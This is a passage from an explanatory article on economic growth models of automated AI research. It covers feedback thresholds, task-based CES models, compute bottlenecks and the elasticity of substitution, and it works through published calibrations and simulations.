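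The 9 percent figure is an average, so the latest models could still be above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is rising, because the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also cite an Anthropic comparison of decisions in AI research, in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for the company's 2025 models. If the response had risen linearly from zero over the 16 points, it would now be twice its average, or 0.173, just above the threshold.

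Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who cowrote the paper, call its calibration "very loose" in a METR note about it. They say the effect of capability on algorithmic progress is the most uncertain link and that they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

### How the verdict moves

Each row of the table after the baseline changes one input.

| Change | Return to research | Response of effort to capability | Response of capability to efficiency | Product |
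|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 1 | 0.087 | 6.5 | 0.56 |
| Efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year | 1.14 | 0.087 | 6.5 | 0.64 |
| Efficiency grows 10-fold a year | 2.1 | 0.087 | 6.5 | 1.18 |
| Engineers gain 2-fold, not 4-fold | 1 | 0.043 | 6.5 | 0.28 |
| The 4-fold gain applies only to labor, at 41 percent of spending | 1 | 0.036 | 6.5 | 0.23 |
| The response has risen steadily from zero | 1 | 0.173 | 6.5 | 1.13 |
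| Efficiency raises capability half as much as training compute does | 1 | 0.087 | 3.25 | 0.28 |

The twofold gain is the top of the 1.4 to 2 range in a METR survey of technical workers. The baseline's largest error is probably that it treats a gain in engineers' productivity as a gain in total research effort, even though the laboratory's experiment chips haven't become more productive. The fifth row corrects this. If the fourfold figure is also too high, today's loop is well below the threshold even if the response has doubled from its average.

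The last row matters because nobody has directly measured how capability responds to efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues assume that it responds as it does to training compute, but the slope they use comes from a comparison of different models. Larger models are usually newer, so the slope may include some of the benefit of better algorithms. If many algorithmic gains work only at larger scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, capability would also respond less to efficiency at a laboratory whose training runs had stopped growing.

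The numbers in the row with tenfold growth in efficiency, which looks like the best case for acceleration, don't fit together. With a slope of 6.5, tenfold growth in efficiency and 4.5-fold growth in training compute would raise the index by about 25 points a year, but the actual gain was 16 points over more than a year. The tenfold rate and the slope can both be right only if training compute grew less than 1.2-fold a year. That is unlikely, though data on training compute since 2024 are scarce. If training compute kept growing 4.5-fold a year, the slope is at most 4.2 and the product at most 0.76.

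So the three terms shouldn't vary independently. A higher estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress raises the estimated return to research, but also implies that each efficiency gain added less capability.

Tadepalli points out that Cunningham and colleagues measure these responses directly, while he derives his from a model of research tasks. He says his approach needs more assumptions but makes better use of historical data.

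### More copies as well as better ones

The three-term condition leaves out the extra copies that one-stage models count. Cunningham and colleagues include them in an appendix by adding a second feedback loop for the efficiency of running models. Capable AI systems find ways to run AI with less compute, and the resulting extra AI labor also helps improve training. The strengths of the two loops add up, so together they can sustain an acceleration that neither could alone.

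A simple case shows how much this matters. Suppose each gain in training efficiency reduces the cost of running an AI researcher by the same proportion, and capability raises the number of effective researchers with an exponent (γ) of 0.15 to 0.3, as before. If the return to research is 1, progress accelerates when AI researchers take up more than

1 / (1 + 6.5 × γ)

of the research budget. This is about a third of the budget at a γ of 0.3 and half of it at 0.15, compared with half and nearly all of it without the extra copies. Even a third is probably far above today's share, but the share of research compute that OpenAI spends on coding agents is growing quickly.

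Extra copies may add less than this formula implies. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR test in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents' results stopped improving after a few thousand dollars of spending per run.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

So far C has been a single number, but the ability to improve algorithms may not grow at the same rate as the ability to do other useful work. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capability, which helps AI research, from broad capability, which raises economic output. Only narrow capability enters the condition for a self-sustaining acceleration in algorithms. An AI system that became extremely good at making training runs cheaper could therefore drive the feedback loop just as strongly even if it remained mediocre at managing a building project.

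The growth rate of broad capability equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency times the elasticity of broad capability with respect to efficiency. If this elasticity falls fast enough as efficiency rises, growth in broad capability can slow while growth in efficiency speeds up. Suppose each one percent gain in efficiency raises the growth rate of efficiency by 0.1 percent but lowers the elasticity by 0.2 percent. Once efficiency has risen a thousandfold, it grows about twice as fast as at the start, and broad capability grows about half as fast.

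Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely than a broad one in the near term. Computers can quickly check whether a new algorithm trains a model faster, a proof is correct or a program runs, so AI systems can practise these tasks on a huge scale. Other abilities may depend on data that better algorithms don't supply. But a narrow acceleration could also lead to a broad one. A system optimised for benchmark scores might discover a way for models to learn from very few examples or to keep learning while in use, and either would help with almost any work.

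There is little evidence that the two are already diverging. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm in the past three years. That could be because broad capability is lagging, or because firms are slow to adopt AI that is already capable enough.

The split also complicates the 15 percent threshold, because the Epoch index combines many benchmarks. If AI systems improve faster at AI research than at the other tasks in the index, each extra point brings more research ability than the last, and effort responds more strongly even if nothing else changes.

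Broad capability matters to the loop once laboratories can buy more chips. More useful AI systems earn more revenue, which pays for larger training runs that produce more capable systems. Cunningham and colleagues' extended condition adds the strength of this economic loop to that of the research loop.

AI companies' revenue has reportedly tripled each year. If growing capability had caused all of that growth, each index point would have brought 7 to 10 percent more revenue, and the loop through training compute would have a strength of 0.45 to 0.67. Added to the baseline 0.56, that gives a total slightly above 1. This overstates the loop's strength, because revenue also grows as more customers adopt existing systems, and laboratories pay for much of their compute with investors' money. Still, a laboratory that is below the threshold with a fixed number of chips could be above it when its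 chips grow with its revenue, although new data centers take years to build.

### When compute drives software progress

Whitfill and colleagues also use two stages, but they drop labor from the research stage and keep only experiment compute. They use the Jones equation with experiment compute as research effort, so efficiency grows r times as fast as experiment compute in the long run. In the training stage, efficiency multiplied by training compute determines METR's time horizon. With their estimate that one percent more training compute lengthens the horizon by 0.45 percent, the two stages together give

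growth of time horizon = 0.45 × (growth of training compute + r × growth of experiment compute)

The growth rates here are logarithmic. If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate, the horizon's growth is proportional to that rate. When a laboratory halves its growth in compute, training compute and efficiency both grow half as fast, and so does the horizon. Efficiency slows because, in this model, better algorithms come only from more experiments, which require compute.

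The table gives the horizon's doubling time with r = 0.95, a value they use in an appendix. The last column assumes that algorithms keep improving at the old pace regardless of compute.

| Growth in compute | Experiments are the only research input | Algorithms keep their old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold a year | 190 days | 190 days |
| 2.1-fold a year (half the growth) | 380 days | 255 days |
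| None | No steady doubling | 390 days |

The slowdown forecast uses OpenAI's projected spending on compute, which grows at close to the historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. Under this forecast, AI systems reach a one-month horizon at 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years, because the 80 percent horizon is shorter today and more of its growth has to happen after spending growth slows.

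These delays would be longer if each increase in compute lengthened the horizon less than the last. The gains leveled off slightly at the largest sizes among the Llama and Qwen models they tested. Allowing for this raises the delay in reaching a one-week horizon at 50 percent reliability from two years to seven.

The forecast depends on leaving out labor, and the paper acknowledges that this rules out a software-driven acceleration. The omission in effect sets the weight on compute to 1, so even an unlimited supply of AI researchers would add nothing. Historical data can't test this assumption because laboratories' staff and compute grew together.

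In an appendix, they add human staff growing 1.6-fold a year and find that halving compute growth slows the horizon's growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. They appear to have swapped the weights for labor and compute, because they give labor about two thirds, while their source, Ho and Whitfill, give that weight to compute. With the weights reversed, the slowdown is about 47 percent.

Nearly free AI labor makes a larger difference. Suppose compute growth halves just as AI researchers raise the growth of the laboratory's labor from 1.6-fold to sixfold a year. With a one-third weight on labor, the horizon's growth then slows by only about 30 percent. This assumes a Cobb-Douglas production function. If labor and experiments are complements instead, the benefit fades as labor grows.

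A compute slowdown would also take time to affect algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues assume that efficiency growth adjusts to compute growth at once, because half of any gap closes within months at current rates. With a parallel exponent of 0.5 and compute growth halved to 2.1-fold a year, closing half the gap would take almost two years. Algorithms would therefore improve faster than the formula predicts for a while, and the nearest milestones would come somewhat earlier than forecast.

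Recent progress is also hard to explain with the compute-only model. The horizon has grown about 50 percent faster since 2023 than over the whole period since 2019, so the model requires compute to have grown about 50 percent faster too. Otherwise, some other input, such as AI labor or better post-training, has become more important.

### A threshold for feedback with delays

A model from outside economics arrives at the same threshold. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, asks whether a small gain in AI research ability grows or fades as it passes through successive generations of systems. It grows if

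χ × a / σ > 1

Here a is how much an increase in ability raises the productivity of later research, χ is the share of that gain that survives testing, review and training into the next system, and σ is how fast further progress gets harder. If ability is the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, σ equals β, and χ × a equals the parallel exponent times the response of effort to efficiency. The left side is then r × ε, the same product as in the Jones model. Burtsev acknowledges that the condition is close to Cunningham and colleagues' condition.

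Burtsev adds a delay before each gain feeds back into research. If the product is 1.2 and the delay is half a year, a small lead can grow by at most about 20 percent every six months, however fast the research goes. Ord's generation time caps growth in a similar way. In Burtsev's model, progress also gets harder without bound as a research approach nears its limit, so the loop eventually falls below the threshold unless researchers find a new approach.

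In his simulations, the time between human-level AI and superintelligence ranges from 72 years with no feedback to less than six months with the strongest feedback, depending on a. He chose the values of a to illustrate different patterns, so the simulations give no reason to expect any particular outcome. His claim that more compute speeds up progress without affecting the threshold holds only if the response of effort doesn't depend on compute. If labor and experiments are complements, more experiment chips raise that response and can push a laboratory over the threshold.

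His most useful addition is a version with several laboratories that learn from one another. Suppose each of three laboratories has a loop strength of 0.6 on its own and gains another 0.25 from each of its two rivals. Each is below the threshold alone, but together they reach 1.1, so their progress accelerates. The 0.56 from Cunningham and colleagues' calibration may already include some of this effect, because it combines one company's gain from AI with an estimate of algorithmic progress across the whole field.

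## Research as many tasks, some of which cannot be automated

Research consists of many different jobs, from cleaning data to choosing the next experiment, and AI systems become good at them at different times. Nearly every model so far treats research labor as a single quantity that AI can enlarge or improve. In task models, AI instead takes over a growing share of the jobs, and the jobs it can't do limit overall progress.

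### How tasks add up to a CES function

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones model research as a continuous range of tasks, all of them essential. AI can do a share f of the tasks, and people do the rest. Later authors extend this model.

Let H be the number of human researchers and Q the amount of AI labor, in the same units. If the laboratory spreads each kind of labor evenly over its own tasks, every task that AI does gets Q/f and every human task gets H/(1 − f). Research effort combines all the tasks:

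R = [f × (Q/f)^ρ + (1 − f) × (H/(1 − f))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Collecting the terms in f gives

R = [f^(1−ρ) × Q^ρ + (1 − f)^(1−ρ) × H^ρ]^(1/ρ)

This is a CES function of AI labor and human labor, with weights that shift as automation proceeds. Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, not between thinking and experiments. Aghion and colleagues focus on the case where σ is below 1. If σ were above 1, human researchers would not be necessary, and growth would explode even if AI took over no further tasks.

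Raising f spreads AI labor over more tasks and concentrates people on fewer. This helps only while each AI task gets more labor than each human task. Otherwise, the laboratory does better to leave the new tasks to people.

### The cost disease in a laboratory

In 1967, the economist William Baumol observed that sectors with fast productivity growth, such as farming, shrink as a share of the economy, while sectors that improve slowly take up a growing share. This pattern is called Baumol's cost disease. Aghion and colleagues conclude that growth may depend less on what we do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

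The imagined laboratory with 1,000 people and 2,000 AI researchers illustrates cost disease in AI research. If AI can do half of the tasks and σ is 0.61, research effort is about 2,720. Tadepalli takes this value of σ from an Epoch AI model of the whole economy because nobody has estimated σ between research tasks. If each input is paid its marginal product, the half of the tasks done by people accounts for 61 percent of the cost of research.

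If algorithmic efficiency then doubles ten times, the same chips run about two million AI researchers. Effort rises to only 5,840, and the human half accounts for 99 percent of the cost. One percent more AI labor would add less than 0.01 percent to effort.

The outcome is better if AI keeps taking over new tasks. Aghion and colleagues consider the case in which AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. If the fraction is 10 percent, the number of people on each remaining task grows 11 percent a year with no hiring. As long as AI labor stays abundant, effort grows faster still, by about 31 percent a year at σ = 0.61, because there are also fewer tasks left to hold the others back. By the steady-path rule, algorithmic efficiency then grows at r times the growth rate of effort. Continued automation therefore sustains steady progress without growth in the number of researchers,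 but progress doesn't accelerate.

If AI does a fixed share f of research tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1, growth can't explode unless AI does every task. Under Cobb-Douglas, where σ equals 1, growth can explode if f is large enough, even when it is below 100 percent.

### Work that needs people and work that needs chips

A research task may be impossible to automate either because only people can do it or because it needs compute for an experiment, such as training a model to see whether a new method works. More human or AI labor doesn't help with the second kind.

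For human-only tasks, let AI labor grow without limit in the CES formula. Since ρ is negative, the AI term disappears and leaves

R = H / (1 − f)^(1/(1−σ))

For compute-bound tasks, measure the output of every task as a multiple of today's, and let b be the share of research that consists of compute-bound tasks. With experiment compute fixed, their output stays at 1. If every other task reaches an output of y,

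R = [b + (1 − b) × y^ρ]^(1/ρ)

As y grows without limit, this approaches b^(1/ρ), which is the same as

b^(σ/(σ−1))

This is the ceiling from the two-input CES with b in place of the compute weight α. The table compares the two ceilings at σ = 0.61, the first as a multiple of what the same people would achieve without AI and the second as a multiple of today's effort.

| Share of research that lags | Ceiling if it needs people | Ceiling if it needs experiment compute |
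|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.9 | 3.0 |
| 0.2 | 62 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 370 | 37 |
| 0.01 | 134,000 | 1,340 |

The human ceiling is higher because people can move to the tasks that AI hasn't taken over. When AI takes over 80 percent of the tasks, five times as many people are available for each remaining task, which puts the ceiling at roughly 12 times 5, or about 62. Automation doesn't free any experiment chips, because the tasks that AI takes over weren't using them.

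Like the two-input ceiling, this one is very sensitive to its parameters. For b = 0.2, it is 2 at σ = 0.3 and about 2,600 at σ = 0.83, the highest σ in Tadepalli's simulations. Using the earlier estimates of α from OpenAI's spending as b would give ceilings between 1.2 and 4.9 at σ = 0.61.

Better AI shrinks the human-only share by doing more of the work that people used to do. The compute-bound share shrinks only if researchers learn to do without some experiments, for example by predicting their results, because writing better code doesn't make a training run unnecessary. Cutting b from 0.2 to 0.1 in this way would triple the ceiling.

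Growth economists have met a similar problem with land and minerals. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, explain that a complementary input in fixed supply eventually limits output even when machines do all the work, and that its share of income rises towards one. They doubt that natural resources will limit output soon, because their share is below 5 percent and isn't noticeably rising. Compute's share of AI research spending is many times larger. It has also been rising, but this isn't a sign of a bottleneck, because compute has mostly grown faster than staff. It would be much better evidence if compute's share kept rising while AI labor grew faster than experiment compute.

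### Two conditions for acceleration

Tadepalli puts the task model inside Jones's equation and asks when progress accelerates on its own with staff and chips held fixed. In his model, better algorithms increase both the research output of each chip on tasks that AI can already do, which he calls efficiency, and the automated share f (α in his notation), which he calls capability.

Each has to improve fast enough:

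- **Efficiency:** when cumulative research effort doubles, the AI labor supplied by the same chips has to more than double.
- **Capability:** when cumulative research effort doubles, the ceiling that human-only tasks set on research has to more than double.

The second condition is easier to meet than it may sound. At σ = 0.61, the ceiling doubles each time AI takes over about 24 percent of the work still left to people. If tasks were perfect complements, AI would have to take over half of that work to double the ceiling.

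The slower of the two determines whether progress accelerates. The imagined laboratory shows why neither can replace the other. The table gives the laboratory's research effort with 1,000 people in every case.

| | AI can do half the tasks | AI can do 99 percent of the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 AI researchers | 2,720 | 3,000 |
| About two million AI researchers | 5,840 | 1.9 million |

If the laboratory adds copies of its AI researchers without giving them new abilities, the cost disease limits its gains. If the AI researchers gain abilities but their number stays fixed, the laboratory has 3,000 workers to spread over all the tasks, and their combined effort can't exceed 3,000. Once AI can do more than two thirds of the tasks, additional abilities add nothing, because there are too few AI researchers for the tasks they can do and people go back to helping them.

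AI never does every task in this model, because the share it does, f, approaches 1 without reaching it. Progress can still accelerate without limit, which seems to contradict Aghion and colleagues. The results differ because f keeps rising in this model. Each improvement in algorithms removes a constant proportion of the remaining human work, so the faster algorithms improve, the faster the bottleneck shrinks. This helps with measurement because researchers can already observe the speed of automation, whereas full automation hasn't happened.

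### Inferring the automated share from time horizons

Nobody outside the laboratories knows f. Anthropic sorted its model research into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one, but it published only the totals. Tadepalli instead infers the growth of f from METR's time horizon, using four assumptions:

1. The difficulty of a task is the time a human expert needs for it.
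2. A model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and no task longer than that.
3. A task counts in proportion to its length, so a ten-hour task has ten times the weight of a one-hour task.
4. Above a few hours, the lengths of tasks follow a Pareto distribution, in which the share of work in tasks longer than T falls as T^(−k).

Under these assumptions, every doubling of the horizon removes the same fraction of the remaining human work. Tadepalli estimates k at 1.31, which makes that fraction 1 − 2^(−1.31), or about 60 percent. The horizon has recently doubled about 2.8 times a year. A laboratory with fixed chips couldn't enlarge its training runs. If it therefore gets only the 46 percent of that growth due to software, AI would take over about 69 percent of the remaining work each year.

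Research staff at the leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year. Together, these numbers give capability returns of 3.45, far above the threshold of 1. This means that the human ceiling rises about 11-fold, or doubles 3.45 times, whenever cumulative research effort doubles.

The weak point of this estimate is the long tail of difficult tasks. METR's suite contains 96 tasks with suitable human times, but k is estimated from only the 15 that took people longer than four hours. If the fit starts at one hour instead, k is 0.52, each doubling of the horizon removes only 30 percent of the remaining work, and the returns fall to about 1.4. If tasks were also perfect complements, the returns would be about 0.5. METR chose tasks it could score, while the slowest parts of real research may include months of failed training runs or an argument about which project should get the chips. A laboratory's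 true tail could well be longer than the one Tadepalli fitted, although the returns would have to fall by more than two thirds before the condition failed.

Assumption 2 also ignores differences between tasks of the same length. Two jobs that each take a person a day may differ greatly in how hard they are for AI, and a model that can complete long programming tasks may still fail at a short conversation with a colleague.

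### What the 49 percent means

The efficiency returns are much closer to the threshold. Tadepalli's central estimate is that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and staff 2.4-fold, which gives returns of 1.07. Each doubling of research effort then makes AI labor about 2.1 times as abundant, barely more than the next doubling requires. The result depends on treating staff as the only past research input. Counting experiment compute as well raises input growth and lowers the returns to 0.8. The estimate also combines different periods, since the staff figures start in late 2022 and the main efficiency figure covers April 2024 to November 2025.

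He then ran 200,000 simulations, each with a random value for every uncertain input.

| | Central estimate | 95 percent interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.5 | 56 percent |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.2 | 85 percent |
| The lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44–2.2 | 49 percent |

Progress accelerates on its own in 49 percent of the simulations, but Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability that it will happen. He chose the ranges to cover the published evidence, and different ranges would give a different percentage. For example, the ranges for k and σ extend much further down than up, so the median capability returns are 2.01 instead of 3.45. His finding that efficiency returns are lower than capability returns in 80 percent of simulations is more robust. Slowing the growth of efficiency would therefore be the most effective way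 to prevent an acceleration, and in the model, lowering efficiency returns by about 6 percent from the central estimate would be enough.

The model leaves out experiment compute, which could change the result completely. Suppose a fifth of research consists of compute-bound tasks, the chips are fixed and experiments don't get cheaper. At σ = 0.61, effort can then never exceed 12 times today's level, so progress eventually slows in all 200,000 simulations. With a parallel exponent of one half, the pace never exceeds 3.5 times today's.

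Better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments use, so a fuller version would need a third condition, that doubling research effort also more than doubles the number of useful experiments. The earlier estimates of the return on experiment efficiency range from 0.44 to 1.2, so this condition might be the hardest to meet, and adding it could only lower the 49 percent.

Leaving out compute-bound tasks also explains why σ seems not to matter. Tadepalli finds that learning the true σ would remove only 2 percent of the uncertainty about acceleration, because σ enters only through the capability condition, which usually holds easily. If the model included compute-bound tasks, σ would be among the most important unknowns.

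One omission works in the opposite direction, because the model excludes an acceleration driven by superhuman research taste.

### Feedback through the rest of the economy

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models AI research as one of several research sectors, with two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes in the model if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

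A simplified example with two sectors shows why a small amount of automation outside software can matter. Suppose AI labor depends on both the efficiency of software and the quality of chips, and the tasks in each sector combine by Cobb-Douglas. A one percent improvement in either raises AI labor by one percent, which raises research effort in each sector by that sector's automated share. Progress accelerates if

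r (software) × f (software) + r (chips) × f (chips) > 1

If AI does all of software research and r for software is 0.8, software alone falls short of the threshold of 1. The historical r for chips was about 5, so if AI also does just 5 percent of chip research, that adds 0.25 and brings the sum to 1.05. The example exaggerates the speed of the loop because it ignores the factories that have to make the better chips.

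The simulation by Davidson and colleagues starts similarly, with AI doing all software research and 5 percent of research in other sectors. They calibrate it to trends in AI progress, and it reaches a singularity within six years. Higher output also finances research in their economy, so this is not a forecast of what software could do alone on today's chips.

They also report that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Speed matters because automating more tasks raises the human ceiling. Under Cobb-Douglas, a sector in which AI does 5 percent of the research keeps gaining from more AI labor indefinitely. If tasks are complements and f stays at 5 percent, AI labor soon stops helping, as the second term in the example shrinks to zero. But each time the remaining human share halves, the ceiling rises 5.9-fold at σ = 0.61 and 2.7-fold at σ = 0.3. If the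 halvings come quickly, the ceiling rises faster than research effort, which stays well below it.

### Weak links and slow growth

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use almost the same kind of model and expect AI to raise growth slowly. They set σ between tasks at 0.3, so output depends heavily on the tasks with the lowest output. If AI became infinitely productive at everything that software does today, about 2 percent of the US economy, output would rise by less than 1 percent. If it became infinitely productive at all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, output would rise by less than a fifth. The formula behind both results has the same form as the compute-bound ceiling, with the share of the economy that AI doesn't improve in place of b. It assumes that nothing else changes, and the gain would be larger if the displaced workers moved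 to the remaining tasks.

Using evidence from US history, they find that automation matters mainly because it moves tasks from people, whose productivity improves slowly, to machines, whose productivity improves quickly. Had the set of automated tasks stayed as it was in 1950, productivity growth in the private business sector up to 2023 would have been 87 percent lower. To measure automation, they asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had taken over in each period, and the conclusion depends heavily on these estimates. Halving the estimated rate of automation reduces the gap between machines' and people's yearly productivity growth from at least 3.6 percentage points to at least 0.1.

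They then let AI automate the production of ideas as well as goods. If AI continues the pattern of the private business sector, annual growth only rises from 2 percent to 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth stayed at today's rate. If the whole economy instead behaves like the computer industry, where machines improved fastest, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and income becomes infinite around 2060.

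Jones and Tonetti also vary what happens to the last tasks. In the first case people keep 3 percent of tasks forever, in the second the human share only approaches zero, and in the third AI eventually does everything. The first case leads to slow growth and the third to explosive growth, but in the private business version the three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

### Where the two camps part

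Economists and AI optimists disagree mainly about how fast AI will take over the tasks that remain, and in particular whether AI research can be automated far ahead of everything else. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the disagreement mostly to how seriously each group takes weak links. That explains only part of it, because the optimistic models include weak links too. Tadepalli treats tasks as complements, and Davidson and colleagues allow for bottlenecks.

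In the estimates that Jones and Tonetti use, machines did 33 percent of tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, so they took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. Tadepalli's central estimate for AI research is 69 percent a year, about 40 times as high. The two rates are compatible because the first covers the whole economy over seven decades and the second covers research tasks done on computers over a few years.

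The models make conflicting assumptions about when research can be automated. Jones and Tonetti assume that research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so it can't be automated any sooner. Davidson and colleagues start with software research already fully automated, while automation in other sectors has hardly begun. The slower view rests on the claim in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) that growth speeds up only once AI has removed the vast majority of weak links. Davidson and colleagues would say that this could happen soon in software research.

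A second, smaller difference is the return to research. Jones and Tonetti base the difficulty of finding ideas on the economy as a whole, which gives a return of about one third, while most estimates for AI software are around 1 or higher. A lower return weakens every loop, so the two models would give different results even with the same speed of automation.

Bayesian Investor, a blogger who heard Jones present the work, objects to this point about speed in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). He thinks automation will come earlier, so he expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fastest case he discusses from the paper.

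For AI research in the next few years, recent data on AI systems are probably a better guide than the history of automation on farms and in offices. But there are much less of these data, and the 69 percent estimate depends on the assumption that AI will automate work lasting weeks as readily as work lasting hours. If the Pareto index were as low as 0.52, the estimate would be 37 percent a year. That is still more than 20 times the historical rate for the economy, so Jones and Tonetti's rate looks too slow for AI research even if Tadepalli's is too fast.

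Compute-bound tasks speed up only with more chips or with experiments that use less compute. If the world's stock of chips kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would be about 1,300 times larger at the end of a six-year intelligence explosion, and the ceiling on research would rise with it. A laboratory that automated its research and tried to accelerate within a few months would face a ceiling close to today's.

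## Whether the ease of substitution changes over time

Every ceiling calculated so far is based on the assumption that σ will keep the value measured near today's mix of researchers and chips even after labor has grown thousands of times. If substitution gets easier, scarce compute may limit progress much less than the formulas predict. If it gets harder, a laboratory's progress could accelerate for a while and then stall.

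Three different changes are often described as changes in the ease of substitution. The elasticity of substitution, σ, can itself change, so that replacing experiments with thinking becomes easier or harder as labor grows. The weights on the inputs can change while σ stays the same, as they do when AI takes over more tasks. Researchers can also adopt a method that combines labor and compute in a new way.

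A higher σ and a lower compute weight can give the same ceiling but very different paths towards it. The table holds compute fixed.

| σ | Compute weight (α) | Effort after a thousandfold rise in labor | Ceiling | Labor needed to get halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 0.5 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 17 times today's |
| 0.83 | 0.5 | 10 | 32 | 14,000 times today's |
| 0.71 | 0.25 | 21 | 32 | 270 times today's |

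A change of method can do more than either, because each new method brings its own ceiling.

### Rigid techniques and a flexible long run

*The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change* (Jones, 2005) treats an economy's production function as a summary of many techniques, each suited to one mix of inputs. A firm that buys more machines but keeps its old technique soon gains little from them. Given time, it can find a technique that suits more machines per worker.

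In an earlier draft on the same theme, Jones (2003), in *Growth, Capital Shares, and a New Perspective on Production Functions*, gives a formula for this. Applied to research, with E* and L* for the mix that a technique suits best, it is

R = [α × (E/E*)^ρ + (1 − α) × (L/L*)^ρ]^(1/ρ) × E*^α × L*^(1−α)

When the laboratory's inputs match E* and L*, the bracket equals 1 and only the Cobb-Douglas part remains. At any other mix, if ρ is negative, effort is below the Cobb-Douglas level.

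The table compares two techniques, with compute fixed, equal weights and ρ = −0.4. One suits today's mix of labor and compute, and the other suits a mix with a thousand times as much labor per chip. The last column shows the case in which the laboratory always has a technique that suits its current mix.

| Labor | Today's technique | Technique for a thousandfold rise in labor | Best technique at each mix |
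|---|---|---|---|
| × 1 | 1 | 0.15 | 1 |
| × 10 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| × 100 | 3.9 | 7.7 | 10 |
| × 1,000 | 4.9 | 32 | 32 |
| × 1,000,000 | 5.6 | 154 | 1,000 |

The new technique would do much worse than the old one today, and it overtakes the old one only when labor has grown 32-fold. The last column shows the envelope, the curve that touches each technique's curve at its best point. It equals the square root of labor, so it grows without limit. An economist would measure a σ of 0.71 by observing the laboratory for a month and a σ of 1 by comparing it over decades.

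Staying on the envelope requires changing methods repeatedly. A technique suited to a tenth of the available labor gives 23 percent less effort than the best technique, and one that is off by a factor of a hundred gives 61 percent less.

### Why the long run might be Cobb-Douglas

Jones's explanation for why the envelope has a σ of exactly 1 depends on how the productivity of techniques is distributed. Suppose a technique yields at most a units of effort per researcher and b units per chip, and the scarcer input sets the limit. Each new technique's a and b come independently from Pareto distributions, so the chance that either exceeds a given level falls as a power of that level, with exponent u for a and v for b.

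To get an effort of y per researcher with q chips per researcher, the laboratory needs a technique with a of at least y and b of at least y/q. The chance that one draw meets both conditions is proportional to y^(−u) × (y/q)^(−v). With N techniques to choose from, the best one lies roughly where N times this chance equals 1, which gives

y ≈ (N × q^v)^(1/(u+v))

Effort per researcher therefore rises with chips per researcher raised to a fixed power, v/(u+v). This is a Cobb-Douglas function, and the power is the weight on compute. Jones checked this by simulating 300 techniques with exponents u = 4 and v = 2. The predicted weight on capital was one third, and the simulation gave 0.336.

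The result requires a and b to be independent. Growiec (2006) allowed them to depend on each other and derived a family of long-run functions that includes both CES and Cobb-Douglas. If the techniques that make researchers most productive also tend to make chips most productive, labor and compute remain complements however long the laboratory has to adjust. In the extreme case, one technique is best for both, so no other technique is worth switching to.

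Pareto distributions also have no upper limit. For AI research with fixed chips, this assumes there is always a method that lets researchers learn more from each chip than the current one does. Even then, a finite stock of techniques restores the ceiling, because the highest b among N techniques is only about N^(1/v). If v is 2, the laboratory needs a hundred times as many techniques to move the point where its stock runs out ten times further.

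### Short-run and long-run estimates

Most of Jones's evidence for a long-run σ of 1 is indirect. Growth in US income per person has shown no trend for 125 years, while computers and other equipment kept getting cheaper relative to consumer goods. In a standard growth model, both can hold in the long run only if production is Cobb-Douglas. He acknowledges that direct estimates of σ between capital and labor are typically below 1.

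Later estimates agree that substitution gets easier over time, but not that σ reaches 1. Chirinko and Mallick (2017), in *The Substitution Elasticity, Factor Shares, and the Low-Frequency Panel Model*, filtered short-run movements out of their data and found that estimates made without this step are 40 to 70 percent too low. Their preferred long-run estimate of σ is still only 0.40.

A wider survey, *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2022), points the same way. It collected 3,186 estimates of the elasticity from 121 studies, averaging 0.9. Correcting for publication bias and two choices of method lowered the average to 0.3. According to the Czech National Bank's *Death to the Cobb-Douglas Production Function?*, journals had preferred estimates close to 1. But one of the two method corrections removes the effect of comparing countries. Differences between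 countries may reflect decades of adjustment, so a defender of Jones could say that this correction throws out some of the long-run evidence.

With equal weights, a σ of 0.40 would cap AI research effort at 1.6 times today's level, and a σ of 0.3 would cap it at about 1.3 times. Such low caps are hard to reconcile with the speed-up METR reported at Anthropic, which is one more reason to doubt that any factory estimates carry over to AI laboratories. Still, the factory estimates leave the long-run Cobb-Douglas form with much weaker support than Jones's theory alone suggests.

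### Redesigning research around scarce chips

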